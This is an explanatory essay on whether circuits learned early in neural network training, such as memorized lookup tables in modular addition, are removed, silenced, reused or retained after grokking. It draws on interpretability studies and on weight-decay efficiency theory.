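# Whether circuits learned early in training persist after a neural network finds a general solution

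## How one network can hold an early solution and a later one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples. Many networks first reach high scores by storing answers or relying on a crude regularity, and only later learn a method that also works on examples outside the training set. Researchers disagree about what happens to the first method. It may disappear from the weights, remain there unused, supply parts of the later method, or continue to influence the output. Even if none of it remains, the order of events in training may still matter.

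One well-studied case comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

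For each pair, the network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output. The loss is a single number that is high when the scores favour wrong answers and low when they strongly favour the right ones. To lower the loss, gradient descent calculates how it would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands of times. This is joint optimization because all the weights move together to reduce the same loss. The program here also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient descent keeps counteracting the shrinkage.

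Both a lookup table and a rule can fit the training pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the lookup table as storing the observed labels with little reusable structure. Nanda and colleagues used their network's weights to work out the rule it had learned. The network places each number on a circle, turns addition into rotation, and scores each candidate answer *c* by adding waves of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at five different frequencies. Each wave peaks where *c* is the correct sum. A single wave also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but the five waves all reinforce one another only at the correct one.

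The network used the table first. Its accuracy soon reached 100% on the training pairs but stayed low on the test pairs. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

### Circuits, ablation and mixtures

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. It consists of weights and activations, the intermediate values that the weights produce for a given input. The lookup table is a memorizing circuit because it holds answers to particular training examples and fails on new ones. The rotation rule is a generalizing circuit.

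Researchers test what a circuit contributes by ablation, which means deleting or overwriting part of the network and observing how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five key frequencies from the trained network's scores, its performance fell to chance. Deleting everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the trained network was adding by rotation, and that whatever else remained in its scores slightly hurt its performance.

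A network can run both circuits at once because their scores are added together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a simple model, in which the network's score for an answer is the rule's score multiplied by one strength plus the table's score multiplied by another. Suppose the pair 100 and 20 was not in the training data. The rule adds to the score for 7, while the table, which has no entry for the pair, adds to the score for some wrong answer, say 31. The network answers 7 or 31 depending on which circuit is stronger. On a training pair, both circuits add to the score for the correct answer, so the network can hold an early solution and a later one in almost any proportion without making a training error. Something other than training accuracy must therefore determine the proportion. The model is simplified in that it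 treats the circuits as separate blocks, each with its own adjustable strength, whereas circuits in a real network may share weights.

### Why the table tends to come first

Storing one answer lowers the loss on one training pair, whether or not the network has stored any others. Each step of a multi-step rule, however, is useful only if the others are roughly in place. In an appendix labeled as speculation, Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is why generalizing circuits arrive late and then quickly. At first every part is rough, so improving any one of them barely changes the loss and the gradients are weak. As one part improves, improving the others lowers the loss more, and progress accelerates. Varma and colleagues built the same effect into their simple model by making each circuit's strength the product of two numbers, so that the gradient on one number depends on the size of the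 other. They started the rule at a very low value, and it grew slowly and the model grokked. When they let both circuits grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay.

Whether a network memorizes first therefore depends on whether it can memorize faster than it can generalize. Nanda and colleagues found that their network generalized at once when it trained on 60% or more of the pairs. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed how long small transformers took to memorize random labels, which no rule can predict, and compared this with how long networks of the same size took to generalize on modular division. Small networks generalized with no delay, even some whose estimated capacity was large enough to store all the training answers. Larger networks memorized much faster, and above a certain size they grokked, memorizing first and generalizing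 later. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which grokking began very closely tracked the size at which the two times crossed (a rank correlation of 0.988), although it was typically about 32% smaller. Whether a network has an early memorizing circuit to remove later thus depends on its size and its training data.

### Learning in stages

In other tasks the early solution is simple. A network that sorts pictures may separate animals from plants long before it separates dogs from cats. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account of why this happens and why the loss often plateaus, drops sharply and then plateaus again. In this account, a solution is simple if it needs few units (neurons or similar components).

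They prove that the best solution available to a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in a wider one, even though the wider network has better solutions elsewhere. This point is usually a saddle, where the loss is locally flat but falls in some directions. Training slows sharply near a saddle, which produces the plateau. The network leaves when one or a few more units grow large enough to matter, and it then moves toward the next saddle.

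The units grow at different times because small differences at the start become large ones. In the simplest equation that Zhang and colleagues consider, a weight grows at a rate equal to its square. If two weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, while the second is still below 0.02. In linear networks, whose output is a linear function of the input, the order depends on the data instead. The pattern that most strongly links inputs to outputs grows fastest, and weaker patterns follow.

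The example of animals and plants comes from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, in which Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a linear network of this kind on a small set of living things and their features. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was separating animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made learning about "sparrow" worse.

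Training does not always proceed in stages. Zhang and colleagues find that large random starting weights generally remove them. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, though they also observed stages in simulations of some deeper ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that the saddle picture applies most directly to early learning and simple settings, and that in large networks it is mixed with noisier effects. However, a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against stages. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite work in which the total loss was smooth, and abrupt gains in particular skills became visible only when the researchers split the loss by type of example. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale in a network that learned to add five-digit numbers. It learned the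 digits of the answer in separate bursts, one of which did not show in the average loss.

The table and the animal–plant distinction are both early solutions, but they relate differently to later ones. The animal–plant distinction is still true once the network can tell dogs from cats, and the finer solution can build on it. The table competes with the rule, since it does the same job in a different way and gives wrong answers on new pairs. One would expect different things to happen to these two kinds of early solution, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from generalizing from one kind to the other.

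### What can become of a superseded circuit

A circuit is superseded when a later circuit can do the same job as well or better. Four things can then happen to the earlier circuit, and the outcome may differ between circuits in the same network.

The early solution may be *removed* from the weights. The standard example is the lookup table in a network trained on modular addition. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay removes this table late in training, in a phase they call cleanup.

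A *silenced* circuit is still present but has no effect on the output. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that in a language model with 30 million weights, one common training recipe left 24% of the units in certain layers nearly unused, while a modified recipe left 1.3%. Such units can be deleted without hurting performance. These figures illustrate how many idle units a network can contain, but they don't show that those units were ever part of an earlier solution.

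A circuit is *reused* if its parts are later used in a new computation. In some of the networks that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the unit that grew during the first stage remains in use while a second unit grows, and together they compute something that neither could alone.

Finally, the early circuit may be *retained* and still shape the output. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training modular adders on amounts of data at which the table and the rule should use weights about equally efficiently. Of 200 runs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in the example they show. A mixture of the two circuits would produce this result, which they call semi-grokking. It was hard to produce, and many other runs hovered at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

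### Four positions

The *removal* position is that training removes superseded circuits. When a circuit takes up weight but no longer lowers the loss any further, nothing counteracts weight decay, so the circuit shrinks. The main evidence comes from modular addition, where *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) treats it as established that weight decay is mainly responsible for the late generalization.

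On the *coexistence* position, old and new circuits both stay active because each handles cases that the other cannot. A rule covers the regular cases, and stored answers cover the exceptions. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) notes that memorization can be useful for high accuracy where simple shared patterns are insufficient. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives some theoretical support, describing a middle range of conditions in which memorizing and generalizing solutions may both be available to the weights.

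Defenders of *reuse* expect later solutions to incorporate components of earlier circuits. They think the old circuit does not survive as a separate mechanism, but the structure of the new solution reflects which components were already available.

The *lock-in* position is that early training commits a network to a basin, a region of low loss in weight space that ordinary training does not leave. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which random variation between training runs sorted networks into clusters that generalize differently, each with its own basin and internal mechanism. These studies show that training on the same task can have different outcomes, but this does not by itself show that the outcome is decided early. The dog and sparrow result is also weaker than lock-in, because an example can matter more at one moment than at another without leaving any difference at the end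 of training.

Removal, coexistence and reuse are claims about what remains in the weights, while lock-in is a claim about what later training can still reach, so lock-in can be true together with any of the others. A network might delete its entire lookup table and still be confined to a basin it entered while memorizing. Lock-in can also fail when the early circuit persists. Varma and colleagues took modular adders that had already learned the rule and kept training them on a much smaller set of pairs. The networks' test accuracy fell to near zero, so learning the rule had not locked them into it.

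How closely a trained network resembles a product of evolution depends on whether its early circuits persist. *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra, suggests that some structures inside a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that others may depend on structures that formed before them, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. In the version published by The Gradient, Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally biological evolution. But if early circuits accumulate in the weights, a trained system may come to resemble an evolved mind, in which older drives still act beneath newer ones, and someone who understood only its newest circuits could misjudge what it will do.

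## The case for removal: how a small transformer sheds its memorized answers

The view that training removes superseded circuits goes back to Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 tracked a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit separately through one training run. Researchers already knew of grokking, but accuracy curves do not show what happens inside the network before test accuracy jumps. One proposal was that the weights drift at random among settings that fit the training data until they reach one that generalizes. Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule the finished network used, then went back through saved copies of the weights to see when that rule had appeared and when the memorizing circuit had disappeared.

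### The network and its rule

The modular adder is a one-layer transformer. It reads three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign, and produces its 113 scores at the equals sign. Each symbol enters as a list of 128 values called its embedding. Four attention heads move information about both numbers to the equals sign, where a block of 512 neurons processes it.

Training ran for 40,000 steps, each using all of the roughly 3,800 pairs. It used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size separately for each weight and applies weight decay directly to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. Without gradient updates to offset this, a weight would halve in about 700 steps.

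The five frequencies of the rotation rule are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency *k* means that counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle *k* times. At frequency 14, each unit is a turn of 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. To add 100 and 20, the network proceeds as follows:

1. The embedding represents 100 by the sine and cosine of its angle, which is 140.2 degrees once the full turns drop out. It represents 20 in the same way, at 172.0 degrees.
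2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine them through the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 312.2 degrees, the sum of the two angles.
3. The last weights score each candidate answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 312.2 degrees. The number 7 sits at exactly 312.2 degrees, so its gap is zero and its score is 1, the highest possible.

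With a single frequency, some other candidates score almost as high as 7. The candidate 15 is eight units away from 7, and eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full circle, so 15 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, it scores −0.990. The candidate 23 scores above 0.96 at both of these frequencies but below zero at frequency 52. Adding all five waves gives 7 a much higher score than any other number.

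Nanda and colleagues found this rule in the network's weights and activations as well as in its answers. A sum of five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency each. The embedding also gives substantial weight to a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly use, so the weights contain some structure that has little effect on the output. The sixth frequency could be the start of a wave that training never completed, but the analysis does not establish this.

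### Measuring the table and the rule separately

The rule uses a few known frequencies, so researchers can separate it from the rest of the scores. A Fourier transform rewrites the scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, and researchers can then delete selected waves. Nanda and colleagues built two measures this way and applied them throughout training.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those the final rule uses. It is low when the rule can give the right answers by itself.

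*Excluded loss* does the reverse, deleting only the waves of the final rule and measuring the loss on the training pairs alone. A table of stored answers should have no preferred frequency, so its contribution should be spread over thousands of waves and mostly survive the deletion of a few. Excluded loss is therefore low when the table can answer the training pairs without the rule.

Both measures depend on knowing the final rule. Networks that start from different random weights settle on different frequencies. If this network had once used a frequency for addition and later dropped it, excluded loss would have counted that computation as part of the table. The analysis also assumes that the table is spread evenly over the waves, which is reasonable for stored answers.

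### The three phases

The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss (table alone) | Restricted loss (rule alone) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

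During circuit formation, the network answers the training pairs perfectly and the test pairs badly for 8,000 passes. The training loss stays flat because the rule contributes more to the training answers as the table contributes less, and the sum of the squared weights falls. In cleanup that sum drops sharply, and the remaining weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, since the finished rule solves the task with less weight than the table.

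The generalizing circuit thus exists well before test accuracy rises, but until cleanup, the table's wrong scores on unseen pairs outweigh the circuit's correct ones. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting everything except the five key frequencies from the scores at earlier points in training. The network could then generalize at a stage when the intact network could not. On this account, the jump in test accuracy comes more from losing the old circuit than from forming the new one.

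The curves roughly fit that account. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its slope changes when the jump begins, so the rule is still improving while the table is being removed. Excluded loss has stopped rising by then, so much of the table's decline must come before cleanup. The plateau can't show how much of the table is left, because excluded loss would be similar whether the table was too weak to answer or gone entirely. The sharp fall in the size of the weights is better evidence that cleanup removes something rather than just suppressing it.

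Later work supports the claim that the rule comes first. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines simpler networks, without attention, that learn modular addition. The researchers extracted the timing of the waves from the weights and used it to build idealized networks. These reached substantial accuracy even when the timings came from a network that had fitted its training data but did not yet generalize at all. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens a correct algorithm "that was already there". The idealized networks show that the weights contained the information, but they are weaker evidence that the original network was already computing with it, because the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes one memorization phase, in which the weights grow rapidly, followed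 by two stages of generalization.

### What is left at the end

Removal is not quite complete. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. In four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, it fell by 70% to 74%.

The effect is smaller than the percentage suggests. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability above 99.9999%, so the residue changes no answers. The residue also may not be left over from the table, because the neurons only approximate the multiplication in the rule, and their errors would also show up as stray waves. In terms of the four fates, the table is gone as a working circuit, though a faint trace of it may persist.

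### The role of regularization

Regularization is any pressure during training that discourages complicated solutions, and weight decay is the most common kind. Without it, the modular adder memorized its training pairs and never generalized. Excluded loss did not rise in that run either, which suggests that the rule never formed. Weight decay therefore seems to do more than remove the memorized answers after a better circuit has replaced them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also drives the replacement, because each improvement in the rule lets the network keep the same training loss with smaller weights. Weaker weight decay slowed grokking.

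Nanda and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, also produced grokking when it switched off 20% or 50% of them. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not, at any of the three strengths they tried. This is a little surprising, because such a penalty is a standard way to push individual weights to zero. They guess that the rule has to be spread across many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and the other penalty discourages. Other researchers have observed grokking without explicit regularization, alongside bursts of instability in training, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that these bursts regularize the network implicitly.

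Whether the network removes its table of memorized answers also depends on the table's size. With a modulus of 53 instead of 113, there are only about 840 training pairs to store. Networks trained on this smaller task never generalized with the original weight decay, but did when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues think the smaller table required little enough total weight to survive the weaker decay. With a modulus of 401, the training set was so large that the network learned the rule at once, without a memorizing phase.

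### Repeating the result on other tasks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to group operations. A group is a set of actions that can be done in succession, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both. Trained on 40% of all pairs, it memorized first and generalized much later. Restricted and excluded loss again showed memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, but this time the phases overlapped somewhat.

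The general rule in these networks represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. The rotations in modular addition are a special case. Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, but the circuits were rather arbitrary, since the networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. As in modular addition, deleting what the rule did not account for improved performance. The researchers suspect that part of the unexplained activity in the neurons is a by-product of approximate multiplication, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting it as leftover memorization.

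The same experiment contains an early circuit that was not removed. About 250 passes into training, the main network learned to track the sign of a rearrangement, which records whether it amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The sign works on unseen pairs but only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. Around pass 50,000, the network learned a second set of matrices that can identify every rearrangement without the sign. Yet at the end of training, 200,000 passes later, seven of the 128 neurons still computed the sign. Deleting the sign's contribution raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, which is a large relative increase but leaves nearly every answer correct. Deleting the later circuit's contribution raised the loss to 7.55, worse than guessing.

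So the network kept an early circuit that a later one could replace, even though weight decay of the same strength removes lookup tables. The early circuit survived because the sign takes little computation and always agrees with the correct answer, so it keeps adding to that answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues also trained smaller networks, some of which discarded the sign circuit late in training as a more powerful one took its place. Competition for neurons seems to have caused the removal in these networks, since the larger network kept its sign circuit even after a better one had formed.

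Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked at individual neurons instead of waves. In their task, sparse parity, each input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and had to learn from 1,000 examples which three values to multiply. To see which neurons mattered, the researchers deleted those with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions began to change.

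While the network was memorizing, its predictions depended on a large share of its neurons. After grokking, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce its predictions completely in each of five runs. These neurons had been largely inactive during memorization and grew rapidly just before the jump, while the others slowly decayed. The neurons most active during memorization grew slightly at first, but Merrill and colleagues report that they then "die out", with most of their weights approaching zero. This is a clear case of removal with little sign of reuse, since the early and late circuits used largely different neurons.

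In sparse parity, however, the order of events differs from that in the modular adder. The jump in test accuracy coincides with the rapid growth of the new circuit, and the old neurons fade more slowly. The new circuit appears to dominate the output before the old one has disappeared. A jump in test accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that an old circuit has just disappeared.

Merrill and colleagues also question whether the first circuit only memorizes. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy was above chance even before grokking. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs that could be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the memorized answer, since 20 plus 100 equals 100 plus 20. On division, where swapping does not work, accuracy before grokking was near zero. Cleanup may therefore remove a table of answers that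 already reflects a simple rule, that order does not matter in addition.

The sequence depends on the set-up. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking in all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication, across four primes, but none on its version of sparse parity. There, the memorizing solution did not have larger weights than the general one, so weight decay did not favour a switch, and the networks learned the useful features directly.

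### The same rule in circuits of different sizes

Neurons freed from a memorizing circuit could be useful later. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides the best evidence on this, from networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers that learned addition modulo 31. The study varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm of angles and waves, but the number of neurons that carried it varied widely. Under a standard rule, the first layer behaved as if about 154 of its neurons contributed equally, and about 84 had outgoing weights so small that they were nearly unused. When every neuron received a learning signal of equal strength, the first number rose to about 254 and the second fell to zero.

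The timing fits the removal account. When the network had just fitted its training data, its outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over the neurons. They became concentrated in fewer neurons during the long period before generalization and changed little afterwards. This does not prove that each neuron that lost its outgoing weight had once stored answers, because random starting weights are also spread fairly evenly.

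A comparison between learning rules supports removal more directly. Under some rules, networks fitted the training data but had not generalized after 15,000 passes. These networks still had a large amount of weight in directions that have no effect on the training answers, between 26 and 135 on the researchers' measure. The rules that led to grokking reduced it to between 5.3 and 8.5. Among networks trained with the same rule, however, the measure did not predict which would generalize.

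The nearly unused neurons were spare capacity. The researchers could delete 62% of the neurons in the concentrated network's first layer, starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, and keep test accuracy above 90%. In the evenly spread network, they could delete only 20%. The concentrated network also adapted faster to subtraction, which uses the same angles in a new combination. It needed 640 passes, compared with 1,540 for the spread network and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. In a further experiment, removing the nearly unused neurons beforehand slowed adaptation from 652 passes to 1,204, so the network had been using them to learn the new task. On multiplication, which does not use the same angles, every network pretrained on addition learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. However, the concentrated network lost accuracy faster than the spread network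 when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

All of this evidence comes from small networks and exact tasks. Nanda and colleagues point out that they studied one simple task, solved by a single circuit, while larger models use many circuits to solve much harder problems. Modular addition also has no exceptions, so once the network has learned the complete rule, it no longer needs any memorized answers. The same is true of the group operations and sparse parity.

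## When weight decay deletes a circuit and when it only shrinks it

Weight decay erased the lookup table in the modular adder. Decay of the same strength left the sign circuit in the network that combined rearrangements, even though a later circuit could replace it. Varma and colleagues theorize that what happens to a circuit depends on how much weight it needs to produce its scores. Their theory implies that decay drives a superseded circuit to zero under some conditions and leaves it indefinitely at reduced strength under others.

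### The cost of a circuit

Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores, which raises the probability it gives to the correct answers. Larger scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks weights, so training settles where the two effects balance.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. They measure the size of the weights by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the table and the rule give the same scores on the training pairs but the rule has a smaller norm, strengthening the rule and weakening the table lowers the total penalty without raising the training loss.

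On this account, grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. In a simplified model that tracks the strength of each circuit, grokking occurred when the generalizing circuit was twice as efficient as the memorizing one. When it was half as efficient, it never grew and test loss stayed high.

Which circuit incurs the smaller weight decay penalty depends on the amount of data. The table must store each new training pair, but the rule already covers it. The table's penalty should therefore rise with the size of the training set while the rule's stays the same. The table should have the smaller penalty with a handful of pairs, and the rule should have it with thousands. The two penalties are equal at the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted that this size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, since stronger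 decay increases both penalties in the same proportion.

### What is left at the optimum

A theorem in the appendix of their paper makes this precise for a network whose output is a sum of separate circuits. Each circuit has a strength *s*, which multiplies its scores, and a norm *P* at strength 1. Multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its scores by *c*^κ (kappa). In a simple network, κ is the number of layers, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. A circuit at strength *s* then has norm *s*^(1/κ) × *P*.

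The optimum is the set of strengths that minimizes

training loss + (α/*q*) × the sum over all circuits of (*s*^(1/κ) × *P*)^*q*

Here α is the strength of the penalty and *q* is its type. Weight decay corresponds to *q* = 2, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to *q* = 1. The theorem has two cases:

- If κ is at least *q*, every circuit that costs more than the cheapest one has zero strength.
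- If κ is below *q*, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to *P* raised to the power −*q*κ/(*q* − κ).

The theorem assumes that all the circuits give identical scores on the training data. The training loss then depends only on their total strength, and the optimum divides that total so as to minimize the weight decay penalty. The penalty on a circuit grows as *s*^(2/κ), where *s* is its strength. When κ is above 2, each additional unit of strength adds less penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the strength. When κ is below 2, each additional unit adds more. A small amount of strength in an inefficient circuit then adds almost no penalty, so the optimum always leaves some there. When κ is exactly 2, each unit in a given circuit adds the same penalty, so all the strength goes to the circuit with the lower penalty per unit.

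In the simulation that Varma and colleagues used to demonstrate grokking, the best solution retains the memorizing circuit. They set the weight norm needed for unit strength to 2 for the table and 1 for the rule, and κ to 1.2. The exponent is 2 × 1.2/(2 − 1.2) = 3, so the rule is 2³ = 8 times as strong as the table. The table therefore keeps one ninth of the total strength and one ninth of the sum of squared weights. The rule's output outweighs the table's on every test pair, so someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that the table had gone.

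The table's share falls quickly as κ rises. With the same two costs, the formula gives:

| κ | Share of total strength that the table keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 1.8 | 0.0004% |
| 2 or more | 0 |

Just below 2, then, the difference between shrinking a circuit and deleting it has no practical importance.

Varma and colleagues chose their values of κ for simplicity, not to match a real network. The number of layers in real networks suggests higher values. In the sparse parity network of Merrill and colleagues, a neuron's contribution is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so κ is 2. The theorem then implies that weight decay deletes the superseded neurons, and they did shrink almost to nothing. The modular adder has more layers of weights, so its κ should be higher still.

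Real circuits do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem does not cover the sign circuit, which raises the scores of 60 answers at once and so does not produce the same training scores as the circuit that could replace it. Circuits can also share weights, and decay cannot remove a shared weight from one circuit without removing it from the other.

### Why training may not reach the optimum

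The theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss, but gradient descent may settle elsewhere. Varma and colleagues do not say so, but their formula implies that training can get stuck at memorization whenever κ is above 2. Suppose the table has its best strength and the rule has none. Giving the rule a small strength ε lowers the training loss by an amount proportional to ε, but raises the penalty by an amount proportional to ε^(2/κ), which is far larger than ε when ε is small. The total loss rises, so the memorizing-only state is a local minimum, even though switching completely to the rule would lower the loss.

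With κ = 3 and the same two weight penalties, moving strength from the table to the rule raises the loss until the rule holds 1/65 of the total strength, and lowers it after that. So the condition that makes deleting the table optimal also prevents a rule that has barely begun to form from replacing it. Real networks do grok, so something must strengthen the rule past this threshold. Random starting weights may do this, since they give many partial circuits some strength from the beginning.

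An experiment by Varma and colleagues shows that a network's starting point affects the solution it reaches. They trained networks on small datasets, starting some from random weights and others from a network that contained only the rule. In every run, the network that started with the rule ended with the lower training loss, so the randomly started networks had not reached the best available solution.

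The failure of the absolute-size penalty in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues may be another example. That penalty has *q* = 1, so the theorem implies deletion over a wider range of κ than for weight decay, yet the networks did not grok. They may have been stuck in a memorizing state. Alternatively, if the rule has to spread over many neurons, as Nanda and colleagues guess, the table may incur a smaller penalty than the rule.

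### How long deletion takes

If a weight receives no gradient, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)^*t* of it remains after *t* steps. In the modular adder, ηλ was 0.001 and cleanup lasted 4,600 steps. Since 0.999^4,600 is about 0.01, a weight with no gradient would shrink a hundredfold during cleanup, and scores that depend on the product of three such weights would shrink a millionfold. Decay alone could therefore have erased the table during cleanup if gradients had stopped maintaining it. With a lower learning rate or weaker decay, as is usual for language models, deletion takes proportionally longer.

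That proviso is harder to meet than it looks, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so a tiny but steady gradient can still produce a full-sized step. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that the step shrinks only when the gradient falls well below the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to the number it divides by. A table that still reduces the training loss very slightly can therefore resist decay for a long time.

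When gradients do become that small, weight decay acts like the squared penalty in the theorem, but with strength equal to the constant times λ. For the modular adder, that strength would be 10⁻⁸ instead of 1. The theorem's ratios do not depend on the strength, so they could still hold, but only if the network trains long enough to reach this balance.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the grokking delay in 384 configurations of small networks learning modular arithmetic. The delay was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64 and to the learning rate to the power −0.50, so doubling the weight decay shortened it by about 36% and doubling the learning rate by about 29%. If weight decay alone set the delay, doubling either would halve it. The weaker dependence is not surprising, because the network must also build the general rule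 during the delay. The amount of data had a much larger effect, and doubling it cut the delay to about a quarter. The fit accounts for 73% of the variation between configurations.

### Testing the theory on transformers

Varma and colleagues tested whether the table needs a larger weight norm to reach a given score as the amount of data grows, using networks that contained only one of the circuits. They obtained tables by training on random labels, and rules by training on large datasets and keeping the networks in which the rule's waves made up more than 95% of the scores. As predicted, tables needed larger norms as the dataset grew, while rules needed the same norm at every size. The norms also varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient tables needed smaller norms than the rules. The theory therefore describes a tendency that a particular network's circuits may not follow.

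The theory also explains why the modular adders lost the rule when they continued training on far fewer pairs. Below the critical dataset size, the table needs smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and expected a sharp transition. Test accuracy did drop from high to near zero over a narrow range of reduced dataset sizes, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave a similar result.

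Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, but here the researchers only took examples away. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that the weight norm each circuit needs helps decide which one a network keeps. On a small enough dataset, the table needs less weight norm than the rule, so training replaces the rule with the table even though the rule generalizes better.

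Semi-grokking, in which a network ends up with a mixture of table and rule, was a less certain prediction, because the theory allows only one circuit to remain even when the two are nearly equally efficient. A few of the 200 runs reached such a mixture. The runs covered 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, with ten random starts at each. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million passes through the data and then rose to 100%, so some apparent mixtures may be slow transitions. The researchers suspect the network found a more efficient version of the rule, because its norm dropped at the same moment.

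The mixtures are hard to reconcile with the layer count, because if κ is above 2 in the modular adder, the more efficient circuit should end up with all the weight. Yet when Varma and colleagues compared the scores from the two circuits in networks that had started with the rule, the ratio of the rule's score to the table's rose smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. That pattern is expected when κ is below 2. Perhaps shared weights change the effective value of κ, or perhaps the table is many small circuits, which decay can delete one at a time. Varma and colleagues also warn that their measurement counts part of the table's score as the rule's.

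The critical dataset size also depended on a network's history. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept". This gap would be expected if an established circuit can persist under conditions where it would not have formed.

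### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' theory relies on weight decay, but some networks grok without it, which they call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They argue that this makes the theory incomplete rather than wrong, because gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. If this effect adds to that of weight decay, networks trained without decay should still grok, but more slowly, as earlier experiments had found.

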